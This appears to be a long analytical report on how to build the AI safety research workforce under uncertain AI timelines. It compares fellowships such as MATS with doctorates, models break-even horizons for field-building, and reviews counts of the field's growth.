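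The method makes people consider how useful they could be in each scenario, but it can choose the wrong plan because it counts each plan's impact only in the scenario it was made for. Suppose someone gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A fellowship would let them achieve 3 units of impact in any scenario, while a doctorate would let them achieve 0, 3 and 6 respectively. The method would choose the doctorate, which scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 under long timelines, over the fellowship, which scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 under short ones. But across all three scenarios, the fellowship's expected impact is 3 units and the doctorate's is only 2.55. The post suggests blending the plans, but mainly for people who dislike risk. Finding the plan with the highest expected impact requires adding up each plan's probability-weighted impact across all the scenarios.

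Readers raised other problems. One thought newcomers overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute, which would bias their estimates towards long plans. Another pointed out that a person's plan affects what they learn about their abilities and about timelines, so a plan that teaches them about both early has extra value.

People also disagree about which timeline offers the most impact. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should focus on short timelines because they are more dangerous, more neglected, and easier to plan for, since the world would still resemble today's. The commenter also thought that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival does if AI comes early. The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at about 50%. Under the basic formula,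 with a five-year median, a doctorate must make someone 1.9 times as productive to be worthwhile.

Forethought's note on leverage, the impact someone can have if a given timeline turns out to be true, reaches a more mixed conclusion. For preventing an AI takeover, it estimates that people who can do direct work now have the most leverage if AI research is automated early in a two-to-ten-year window. For funders, the later part of that window looks better, because money takes time to spend well. For improving the future in other ways, timelines of more than ten years probably offer the most leverage. Part of the reasoning is that the future would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, assuming humanity avoids a takeover. But the note says that its ranking could easily have been different on another day.

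The whole field should not target the same timeline, even if everyone agreed on which was best. If all newcomers began doctorates, the field would have fewer people to respond to early arrival, and if all took fellowships, it might lack experienced researchers in the 2030s. The return from each kind of work also falls as more people take it up. Ord told Wiblin that people should therefore specialise, with some preparing for early arrival and others for late, instead of all treating one date as certain.

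The right specialisation depends partly on a person's current position. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and that a new graduate and a senior government official should time their efforts differently (Qureshi, 2026). The official can influence decisions in 2027 but might lose that position by 2035. The graduate would have little influence in 2027 anyway, and so loses less by training for a few years, provided that TAI arrives late enough for the training to be used.

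## Can growing the field repay the research time it costs?

Suppose two years of field-building effort add one productive researcher, and each recruit takes a year to become useful. The effort then produces more research than it displaced if TAI is more than three years away. If recruits take five years to become useful, TAI has to be more than seven years away. The yield of one researcher for two years' effort is an assumption, and the evidence on the real yield is poor.

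### The multiplier argument

The usual case for field-building is that one person can recruit another. An employee of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds many AI safety programmes, makes this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on direct work, nearly doubles what they achieve over a lifetime.

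Whether this works depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been, since an exceptional researcher gives up more by recruiting, and on whether people of similar talent can be persuaded without much effort. She offers evidence mostly for the second, from surveys and from career stories such as Hobbhahn's and Wu's. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with field-building, but her intuition is that many recent hires at organisations such as METR and Redwood could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would achieve more by doing so. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, so she has seen many programmes up close but also has a stake in their success.

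Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of those hires would be capable of it. Redwood does research itself, while MATS trains others to do it. He thought it very unclear which had the better approach to increasing safety research, though he considered MATS at least competitive.

The argument leaves out when TAI arrives. "The rest of their life" might mean 40 years of research, but if TAI comes in four years and the friend needs one year to become useful, it means three years.

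### The break-even horizon

Let m be the number of extra productive researchers that one person-year of field-building yields, and L the pipeline lag in years. If TAI arrives in T years, each recruit works for T − L years before it does. The year of field-building then produces m × (T − L) years of research, while a year of direct work would have produced one. Field-building is better when:

m × (T − L) > 1, which means T > L + 1/m

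The break-even horizon is L + 1/m years, because the recruits need L years to start and another 1/m years to produce as much research as the recruiter gave up.

| Extra researchers per person-year (m) | Pipeline lag (L) | Break-even horizon if the date is known | Break-even median if the yearly chance of TAI is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 3 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 7 years | 3.6 years |
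| 2 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 5.5 years | 2.0 years |

The last column uses the constant yearly chance k from the previous section. Expected research is then m × exp(−kL) / k, and the column gives the median arrival time at which this equals one year. These medians are shorter than the known-date horizons because recruits keep working for a long time if TAI arrives late. The known-date column is a better guide for someone who thinks late arrival is very unlikely.

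With a five-year lag, raising the yield from 0.5 to 2 shortens the known-date horizon by only a year and a half. Cutting the lag to one year instead shortens it by four years. Someone replying to a question about timelines in the discussion of the Coefficient Giving post claimed that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If the lag is the one to two years estimated earlier for a successful MATS applicant, and m is 0.5, the horizon would be three to four years.

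Todd's objection to Lawsen applies here too. If work is worth 20% more for each year earlier it is done, recruits who start late contribute less value. With a ten-year median and a five-year lag, the yield needed to break even rises from 0.10 to 0.89 researchers per person-year. With a one-year lag, it rises from 0.07 to 0.32.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), the model that supplied the earlier guesses about doctoral students, also shows the effect of lag. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, commissioned it. The model measures research in years of work done now by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Research done a year later counts for 20% less.

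| Use of the money | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduates doing safety research | 340 |
| An exceptional scientist, paid for a year to switch to a highly relevant topic | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | 140 |
| A summer course for undergraduates | 19 |
| The Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 4.7 |

Only the undergraduate stipends beat paying the exceptional scientist, which is a very strong form of direct work. The student group comes fairly close, while the summer course and Atlas fall far short. The model's last step allows for delay, lower productivity early in a career and people leaving AI. That step cut the value of Atlas about 70-fold, because its participants would start so late. It cut the value of the student group only about 20-fold, because some members were already doctoral students who would do research soon. Most of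 the inputs were first-pass guesses, and the modellers had not discussed the Atlas figures with its key organisers, so the ranking is little more than a reason to examine delay closely.

### When recruits also recruit

Recruits can also go into field-building, in which case the field's growth compounds. If everyone knows when TAI will arrive, the best plan under this model is for everyone to recruit at first and switch to research when TAI is L + 1/m years away.

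People recruited with 1/m years left should do research, because that is too little time for anyone they recruit to make up for the time spent recruiting them. Each contributes 1/m years of research, so m of them together contribute exactly the one year their recruiter gave up. People recruited later contribute less, while those recruited earlier contribute more and may do better still by recruiting others first.

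The example below assumes a field of 100 people with m = 0.5 and L = 1. The totals are years of research completed before TAI.

| Plan | TAI arrives after 7 years | TAI arrives after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does research throughout | 700 | 1,000 |
| Half of everyone's time goes to recruiting throughout | about 650 | about 1,360 |
| Everyone recruits for 7 years, then does research | 0 | about 3,500 |

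If TAI takes the full ten years, recruiting for seven years produces three and a half times as much research as not recruiting. If TAI arrives three years early, the field has almost 900 people but has produced no research. Splitting the time evenly loses about 50 years of research in the early case and gains about 360 in the late one, so it is a much safer choice when the arrival date is uncertain.

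If the yearly chance of TAI is constant, the same model implies, absurdly, that if recruiting is worthwhile today, one should keep recruiting and never start research. The expected time remaining never gets shorter, so recruiting will be just as worthwhile next year. This result depends on the mistaken assumption that m stays the same as the field grows. In practice, the people who are easiest to persuade join first, and mentors become scarce.

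Sempere (2020) analyzes this more carefully in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*. He starts from the economics of how a country should divide its income between saving and spending, and adds the option of recruiting. In his model, members also leave or die, and under some reasonable assumptions a patient movement eventually approaches a constant size.

Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a compatible rule of thumb in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), which models how many people know about a movement and how favourably they see it. A young movement should give heavy weight to growth when choosing what to do, but direct work is usually better once the movement is relatively mature. He also argued that direct work recruits people, because it shows that the movement's members are serious and that there is useful work to do. Research by a small field therefore also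 does some field-building, which the table doesn't include.

### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best-known count of the field, estimates that about 1,100 FTEs worked on AI safety in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His earlier estimate, for 2022, was 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

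McAleese's fitted curve for technical staff grows by 21% a year, but going from 300 to 600 in three years requires 26% a year, and going from 400 to 1,100 requires 40%. Part of the discrepancy arises because the curve covers 2010 to 2025, while the totals cover only the last three years. Another part probably arises because his table gives only one staff figure and a founding year for each organisation. If the curve applies that figure to every year since the founding, it counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic from 2021 onwards. The organisations in the table that existed by 2022 add up to about 390 FTEs, well above the 300 he estimated at the time. A curve built this way would overstate the field's past size and understate its growth.

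Readers raised other problems. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety under another name. The list also lacked many Chinese groups and put the researcher's own centre at 10 FTEs, when he would have said 18. In the other direction, it put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. McAleese replied that he had found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. He agreed that he was using employment at safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

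No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. The nearest is a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading AI companies by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She counted about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their staff, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 six months earlier. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in six months, so Olson and McAleese must have defined safety work very differently, and comparing their counts is a poor way to measure growth.

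### Why growth is not the yield

These figures don't give m directly. If everyone in the field recruited full-time with m = 0.5 and a one-year lag, the field would eventually grow about 42% a year, close to the 40% in McAleese's totals. But most of the field does other work, so those who do recruit could have a yield much higher than 0.5. On the other hand, some newcomers would have come without any field-building, because they read about AI in the news or because safety jobs pay well, and this lowers the yield.

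Both corrections fit into one formula. If the field grows by g a year, a share c of the newcomers would not have come without field-building, and field-building takes up a share s of the field's time, then roughly:

m = g × c / s

Suppose the field grows by 40%, and field-building takes 10% of its time and accounts for 30% of newcomers. Then m is 1.2, and with a one-year lag the break-even horizon is less than two years. If field-building instead takes 25% of the time and accounts for 10% of newcomers, m is 0.16 and the horizon is more than seven years. Both pairs of shares are invented, but neither seems unreasonable. McAleese's count doesn't help narrow them down, because it includes training programmes such as MATS among the technical research organisations.

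The formula also ignores people who leave. Replacing them takes recruits who don't show up as growth, so the true yield is somewhat higher.

A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving is relevant to c. The foundation asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, an open-ended question about which four influences had mattered most to their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation's field-building team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%).

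This is decent evidence that programmes influence careers, but several biases probably exaggerate the effect. The foundation found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and all of them knew who was running the survey. The type of question can also change the results a lot. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, surveyed 217 people and ranked their influences in several ways. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose or rated items from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. The 2023 figure comes from the second, more reliable kind of question, but it mainly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, before AI safety was widely known. People who would once have needed a student group to hear about the subject may now find it on their own.

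Both surveys also reached mostly people who had stayed in the field. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 2020 data as primarily about success stories, with very little on people who began moving towards this work and then turned away. A survey of successes can't show how many participants a programme needed to produce one researcher, or how much staff time it took. So even if the 60% were accurate, s, and therefore m, would still be unknown.

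The survey would also count something as a top influence whether someone's work depended on it or just started sooner because of it. Hobbhahn said that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, which would make MATS responsible for years of work by a whole organisation. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. If that was the whole effect, it added about six months of work rather than a career.

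Some recruits may add nothing or do harm. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If so, a yield of 0.5 is really 0.25, and the horizon with a one-year lag lengthens from three years to five. Another reader replied that newcomers can use AI to learn faster, and the commenter conceded that their argument applies much less to policy and communication.

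Other recruits end up making AI more capable. Someone who appears to work for MATS wrote in the same discussion that its former fellows held eight safety jobs for every job in AI capabilities. If a capabilities researcher did as much harm as a safety researcher did good, this would reduce the yield by only an eighth. The commenter thought the harm was far smaller, because so many people already work on capabilities that one more adds little. But a few recruits can matter much more than the average, so a survey of individual careers could not settle whether recruiting has helped overall. One reader loosely attributed the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier efforts to recruit people to reduce catastrophic risks, and suspected that these efforts had done more harm than good so far. Another replied that, by the same loose standard, the efforts should also get credit for a community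 that took the danger seriously long before others did.

### Researchers who do not add up

The break-even model assumes that two researchers achieve twice as much as one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has argued that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, don't "stack" like this. In his view, quadrupling the number of skilled researchers would not solve the problem in a quarter of the time, because the most capable newcomers tend to pursue their own research directions and do little to speed up existing researchers' work.

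We can test the objection by assuming that the field's output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people achieve only twice as much. This leaves the break-even horizon of a single small programme almost unchanged. Each recruit adds less in a crowded field, but so would the recruiter's own research, and the two effects cancel out. They don't cancel if the recruiter is one of the few people with a promising direction and the recruits are not. For such a person, Soares's point is a strong reason to keep doing research.

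For the field as a whole, the square root greatly reduces the gain from recruiting. In the example of 100 people with TAI ten years away, recruiting for seven years and then switching to research produced 3,500 units of output without the square root. With it, the same plan produces barely more than the 1,000 units from doing research throughout, and splitting the time evenly produces about 1,120. The best time for everyone to switch moves from the seventh year to about the fourth, which yields less than a quarter more output than never recruiting.

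Extra people could even slow a field down. In a foreword to his paper on movement growth, Cotton-Barratt (2017) wrote that the ideal community might include the people best placed to contribute and few others, so that the core can still coordinate. For some problems, that community would be quite small.

The square root may overstate the value of late recruits if new directions take a long time to explore. Suppose each newcomer pursues a separate idea that takes five years to test. With a one-year lag, recruiting such a person is useless unless TAI is at least six years away, however high the yield. If there is time, though, a larger field can try more ideas at once, which raises the chance that one succeeds.

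Testing a new model for a hundred dangerous abilities is easy to divide among many people, and a newcomer can take over part of it within weeks. Developing a new theory of how to align a system smarter than its makers is much harder to divide. Field-building close to TAI is therefore most useful when it supplies people for work like testing.

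## What was gained and lost in the move from doctorates to short fellowships?

Short fellowships put people to work on safety research years sooner than doctorates do, with mentors and computing power that few universities can offer. But fellows get much less time to practise choosing research questions. How much this harms the field is unclear, because some fellows already have a doctorate or return to one afterwards, and nobody has compared fellows with similar people who took another route. Short timelines probably made fellowships more popular, but there were other good reasons for the change.

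### How a fellowship works

In summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, in London or online. Each fellow got a mentor, a research manager, housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Most fellows take a paid extension, which brings the training to 9 to 15 months in total. The autumn programme lasts ten weeks and has a new track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building.

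For summer 2026, MATS first used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest. In the track for experimental research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Research experience counted for less if it was far from the applicant's chosen topics. The top 600 or so of the 2,200 applicants then applied to particular mentors, whose rankings decided the offers. Half of the score therefore depended on research skills that applicants had already learned elsewhere, often at a university.

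Other programmes vary the same design. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentors. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, also helps its fellows find jobs or start organisations, according to its *Astra Fellowship*. Some of Astra's mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI take part through their own companies' fellowships, so two programmes may count the same fellow. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week.

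| Programme | Length | Support | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, usually followed by 6–12 months | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing | About 120 offers |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend, and about $15,000 a month for computing | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month, and about $15,000 a month for computing in experimental research | 25 or more mentors in strategy and governance alone |
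| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, part-time | A mentor and a final event that safety organisations attend | More than 130 projects |

OpenAI also launched a fellowship for outside researchers in 2026. Its priorities include overseeing AI systems that act on their own and preventing severe misuse, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

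A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships during the year. It doesn't list the programmes or show how the total was calculated, and its author's research on admissions to these programmes had not yet been published. The largest full-time programmes can account for only a small part of the total. Three MATS intakes of 120 would total 360 fellows, and Anthropic has taken slightly more than 200 in nearly two years. If the estimate is right, most of the rest must come from smaller or part-time programmes.

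A SPAR participant works about 65 to 260 hours in three months, while a full-time MATS fellow works about 480 in 12 weeks. If all 2,000 to 2,500 participants worked full-time for three months, they would do 500 to 625 years of work, about half of what the 1,100 FTEs counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* do in a year. Because many participants are part-time, the actual total would be much less.

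### Did short timelines cause the shift?

MATS began about a year before ChatGPT came out and long before the recent forecasts for 2027 and 2028, so it can't have been founded in response to those forecasts. MATS describes its purpose as fixing a shortage of trained people. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, argued for such programmes this year mainly by saying that one person can recruit another. Constellation mentions the speed of AI progress when it introduces Astra, but none of the three gives an arrival date as the reason to train people for months instead of years.

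Timelines seem to matter more to applicants. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes newcomers who rushed into short-timeline projects. But a reader who replied to Gleave's defence of doctorates said that almost everyone they knew who didn't want one had personal reasons, and mentioned timelines only as an additional reason.

A more direct cause is that many of the best mentors work at AI companies. A researcher at Anthropic can't award a degree but can supervise someone for four months. Companies also have the most advanced models and the computing power to study them. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* lists the lack of both as a drawback of academia, although its author told a reader that computing power was only a "medium-sized" problem. Academics can test many ideas on small models, and some topics, such as interpretability, need little more computing power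 than that. Still, the author often dropped ideas for experiments that seemed to need more than was available.

Companies also gain from short fellowships. Campus Technology links the growth of fellowships to competition for the few people who can do safety research. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on safety, so its fellowship also lets it assess potential hires over an extended period.

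Employers cared little about degrees, which made it easier to skip the doctorate. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning. Ryan Kidd of MATS doesn't think safety research requires a doctorate either. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a reference from a trusted colleague counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellow can earn such a reference in a few months.

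A shortage of doctoral places is a weaker explanation. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out that a place in a decent doctoral programme is often easier to get than a job at a safety organisation. Demand for doctoral funding is also still growing in at least one small scheme, in one part of the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than in 2025, for 14 fellowships. About one in 17 applicants succeeded, nearly the same rate as at MATS. This gives no sign that short timelines have put people off doctorates.

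It isn't certain that fewer people who want to work on safety now start doctorates, since nobody seems to have counted. Fellowships have grown, but some of that growth may be in addition to doctorates rather than in place of them. In its 2024 survey of former fellows, MATS found that 20% already had a doctorate. One respondent had returned to Imperial College to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project, and another was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic.

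So fellowships would probably have spread even if everyone had expected TAI in 2060, though perhaps more slowly.

### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS says that about 80% of its 446 former fellows now work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded a safety start-up. A figure like the 80% can include independent researchers as well as people with jobs. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing independent research. Another respondent had found independent research on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

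Only 46% of the former fellows replied, so the true share still working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is more likely to be below 78% than above it, because successful fellows were probably more likely to reply.

The broadest source, *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, manually reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80% of those who had finished seemed to be working in AI safety. The author worked quickly, used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who counted, and called the result directional.

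It also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all fellows. For MATS, the author found 218 profiles, about half of the 446 fellows MATS reports. A reader suggested that people who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profile, since it means little to employers elsewhere. If the profiles cover half of all fellows, and 80% of the people with profiles work in AI safety, the share among all fellows could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

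Constellation gives a similar figure for Astra, with over 80% of the first cohort now working full-time in AI safety. These figures agree closely, but all of them may be too high because the programmes choose people who already want to work on safety, and those who stay in the field are easier to find.

The 80% figure probably doesn't hold for fellowships in general. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, more than its entire workforce in 2025. If the field kept growing at about 40% a year, it would add only about 440 people, or roughly one for every five fellows. Part of the gap exists because some fellows attend two programmes or already work in the field, and others do independent research, which a count of organisations' staff misses. But the gap is so large that many fellows probably don't find safety jobs soon after they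 finish, unless the estimate of their number is much too high.

Repeat fellowships also make the training longer than it looks. In the dataset of 647 people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The pattern differs between programmes:

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
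| GovAI (governance) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos Network (mainly job placement) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

ERA seems to prepare people for other fellowships, while MATS is more often the last one they do. The dataset's author thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another programme afterwards. Readers were less worried, and one compared the fellows to students who do several internships before they graduate. Another thought some people need six months to change careers and others need three. The true share of repeaters could be higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

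None of this shows what participants would have done without a fellowship. A programme that accepts one applicant in 18 would have an impressive record even if it taught participants nothing. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and people find it hard to judge what they would otherwise have done. Only 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 8% that it had made the work much better.

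A few respondents thought they had lost something. One would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another left feeling they had no place in the field, though they wondered whether this was useful to learn. Some fellows also moved into making AI more capable, though seemingly not many. MATS lists three former fellows who described their work that way, two of them in Anthropic jobs that involved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

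The person who compiled the 647-person dataset has asked for help with the counterfactual question, and a grantmaker who replied had also found fellowships puzzling to evaluate. MATS now scores its applicants, so it may be able to make progress on the question by tracking people just above and just below a cut-off, who should be similar except in their chance of getting a place.

### What a doctorate teaches

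Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who enjoyed his own doctorate, defends the degree as training for a "research lead", someone who comes up with research ideas, picks the best ones and decides what to do when results arrive. He thinks these skills typically take about five years to learn. He doesn't recommend a doctorate to most people in AI safety, and thinks those who want to be excellent engineers learn faster on a good team at a company.

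His main argument is that students get feedback faster from a supervisor than from testing ideas themselves. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore learns from dozens of judgements a year instead of two results. Students can also compare their supervisor's reasoning with that of other professors and older students, until they can predict what each would say and begin to disagree.

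A doctorate also brings three to five years of fairly secure funding, which Gleave considers long enough to try at least two risky lines of research. Supervisors benefit when their students become known for original work, whereas companies often need junior staff to carry out someone else's plan. Students also have to defend their work to sceptical reviewers. When a reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, Gleave agreed that some research groups do this and that students should avoid them. But he thought even an ordinary doctorate teaches habits, such as repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty, that he often finds missing in safety research by people without that training.

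Gleave draws on experience rather than data, and he acknowledges that doctoral programmes may produce good researchers partly because they admit promising people. He considers two alternatives to a doctorate, independent research and jobs carrying out other people's ideas. A year at MATS with a good mentor falls between the two and may teach more of this skill than either, though it allows much less time than a doctorate.

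*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* accepts that freedom to pursue one's own ideas builds good research judgement. But its author, who left a German doctorate, found the feedback poor. Projects lasted months or years, and a student might see a supervisor once a week, who sometimes was not an expert on the topic. Gleave and this author disagree less than it seems, because both think the mentor matters enormously. A student with an attentive supervisor may well learn more than a fellow whose mentor is too busy. MATS found that the mentors who helped least in its own programme generally had little time or little experience.

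Another argument against doctorates is that most academic safety papers, in the author's view, have no effect in the real world, partly because academics don't know which problems companies face. Doctoral students also tend to be unhappy, since they often work alone on hard problems and depend on unpredictable peer review. The author doubts that these points apply equally outside Germany.

Timelines play only a small part in this case. The author mentions them once, when warning that a doctorate ties someone down for three to seven years. The complaints about impact, isolation and feedback would be just as strong if TAI were certain to be 50 years away.

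Gleave's conclusion depends much more on timelines. He says that becoming a research lead looks unattractive if TAI is likely within five years, and much better if it is ten years away. His view of what a doctorate teaches could be correct in either case. One reader replied that a doctorate that tripled the quality of someone's research could be worthwhile even if it halved the time they had left to do it. By the formula given earlier, tripling someone's output would just about justify a doctorate with a median of three years, if the field's growth didn't reduce the value of later work. Nobody has shown that doctorates have such a large effect.

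The choice also affects who else works on safety. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* observes that a safety researcher who takes a doctoral place may displace someone with no interest in safety, which adds a person to the field. If the same researcher turned down MATS, another safety applicant would probably take the place. One person's decision to do a fellowship may therefore add less than the fellowship's average results suggest, while a funded doctoral place outside the usual safety programmes could add a full researcher.

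A student can also combine a doctorate with a short fellowship. Gleave recommends that doctoral students intern at safety organisations, because a doctorate teaches little about which results matter for safety. A reader who defended doctorates suggested something similar, and considered a doctorate the easiest way to get paid for research without already having one.

### Why employers want both longer and shorter trials

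In interviews with MATS in late 2025, employers complained that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. A published paper doesn't settle this, because the mentor may have made the main decisions.

Yet some organisations also wanted trials of only four weeks. They hoped to assess four to five times as many candidates, and accepted that the shorter trials would produce less research. Cutting a 12-week programme to four weeks would only triple the number of candidates, so the rest of the increase would have to come from lighter supervision or larger groups.

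The two wishes are compatible because they concern different abilities. An employer can see in four weeks whether someone writes good code, communicates clearly and fits into the team, but research judgement takes much longer to assess. MATS reported its impressions from the interviews without saying how many employers held each view, so it is hard to know which need is more common.

The 6-to-12-month extension partly addresses the first complaint, because it gives fellows time to run their own project and gives employers more to judge, but it also takes more mentor time per fellow. Four-week trials would help most with jobs that need quick, well-defined work, but employers told MATS they expect AI to take over much of that work within two to five years.

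## Is it faster to redirect established researchers than to train new ones?

Redirecting an established researcher is probably a little faster than training a new one if the researcher can keep using their existing skills, as many people in machine learning can. The larger advantage is that an established researcher may be able to supervise juniors, and could then add several times as much research as someone trained through a fellowship. But scientists rarely move far from their past work, even for large grants, and it is unclear how many of the academics whom safety funders now support are new to AI safety.

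### Why senior people are scarce

The MATS interviews of late 2025 were with funders, think tanks, AI companies, government bodies and other safety organisations. A major bottleneck on the technical side was a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to grow. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. Promising juniors then struggle to get the experience they need to be hired.

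Employers expected AI to make this worse. Senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more routine technical work. At the moment they mostly want "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda.

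Some employers already redirect experienced people. AI companies mostly choose their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because those engineers know the company's systems. In governance, the main shortage was of people who combined knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. Much of this knowledge can't be learned from reading, so a civil servant who takes up AI policy already has what many technically strong candidates lack.

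MATS held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so its findings there are less certain. A shortage of mentors also isn't the limit everywhere, since some large organisations had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers. A reader asked how well the previous edition's findings, from 2024, had held up. The interviewer said nobody had formally checked, but he thought they had been right in direction.

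### What one mentor adds

Suppose an established researcher needs a year to learn the field, then spends 60% of their time on their own research and the rest supervising four juniors, each of whom produces half as much as a full researcher. The juniors stay for two years, after which half become independent researchers, half leave, and four new ones arrive. All of these numbers are assumptions. The table shows the years of research completed before TAI for this person and for a fellow who becomes useful after a year and a half, the middle of the range estimated earlier for successful MATS applicants.

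| Person added to the field | TAI after 3 years | TAI after 5 years | TAI after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former fellow who only does research | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Convert who only does research | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Convert who mentors, if the juniors would otherwise do no safety research | 5.2 | 14.4 | 55.4 |
| Convert who mentors, if the juniors would otherwise do half as much | 3.2 | 8.4 | 30.4 |

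A convert who doesn't mentor is half a year ahead of the fellow, so nearly all of the advantage comes from mentoring. Mentoring takes 0.4 years of the convert's own research time each year and adds two years of research by juniors. With TAI three years away, a funder could pay about three and a half times as much for the mentoring convert as for the fellow, or twice as much if the juniors would have done half the work anyway.

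The advantage disappears if the juniors already have good mentors, and it depends on the convert having something useful to teach them. A machine learning professor can show juniors how to design an experiment, but in the first year may not know any better than they do which safety questions matter. If the convert needs two years before starting to mentor, the best case for TAI in three years falls from 5.2 years of research to 2.6, which is still more than the fellow produces.

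### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best estimate of the cost of redirecting researchers comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside money for research on a particular topic. He compared the text of each call for applications with scientists' earlier publications to measure how much they would have to change their research focus. He then estimated how much funding would compensate them for that change, accounting for how many competitors each applicant could expect.

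The 2018 version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. For that scientist, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine on those monkeys and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. The fourfold increase is in expected funding, which includes better odds of winning a grant as well as a larger award.

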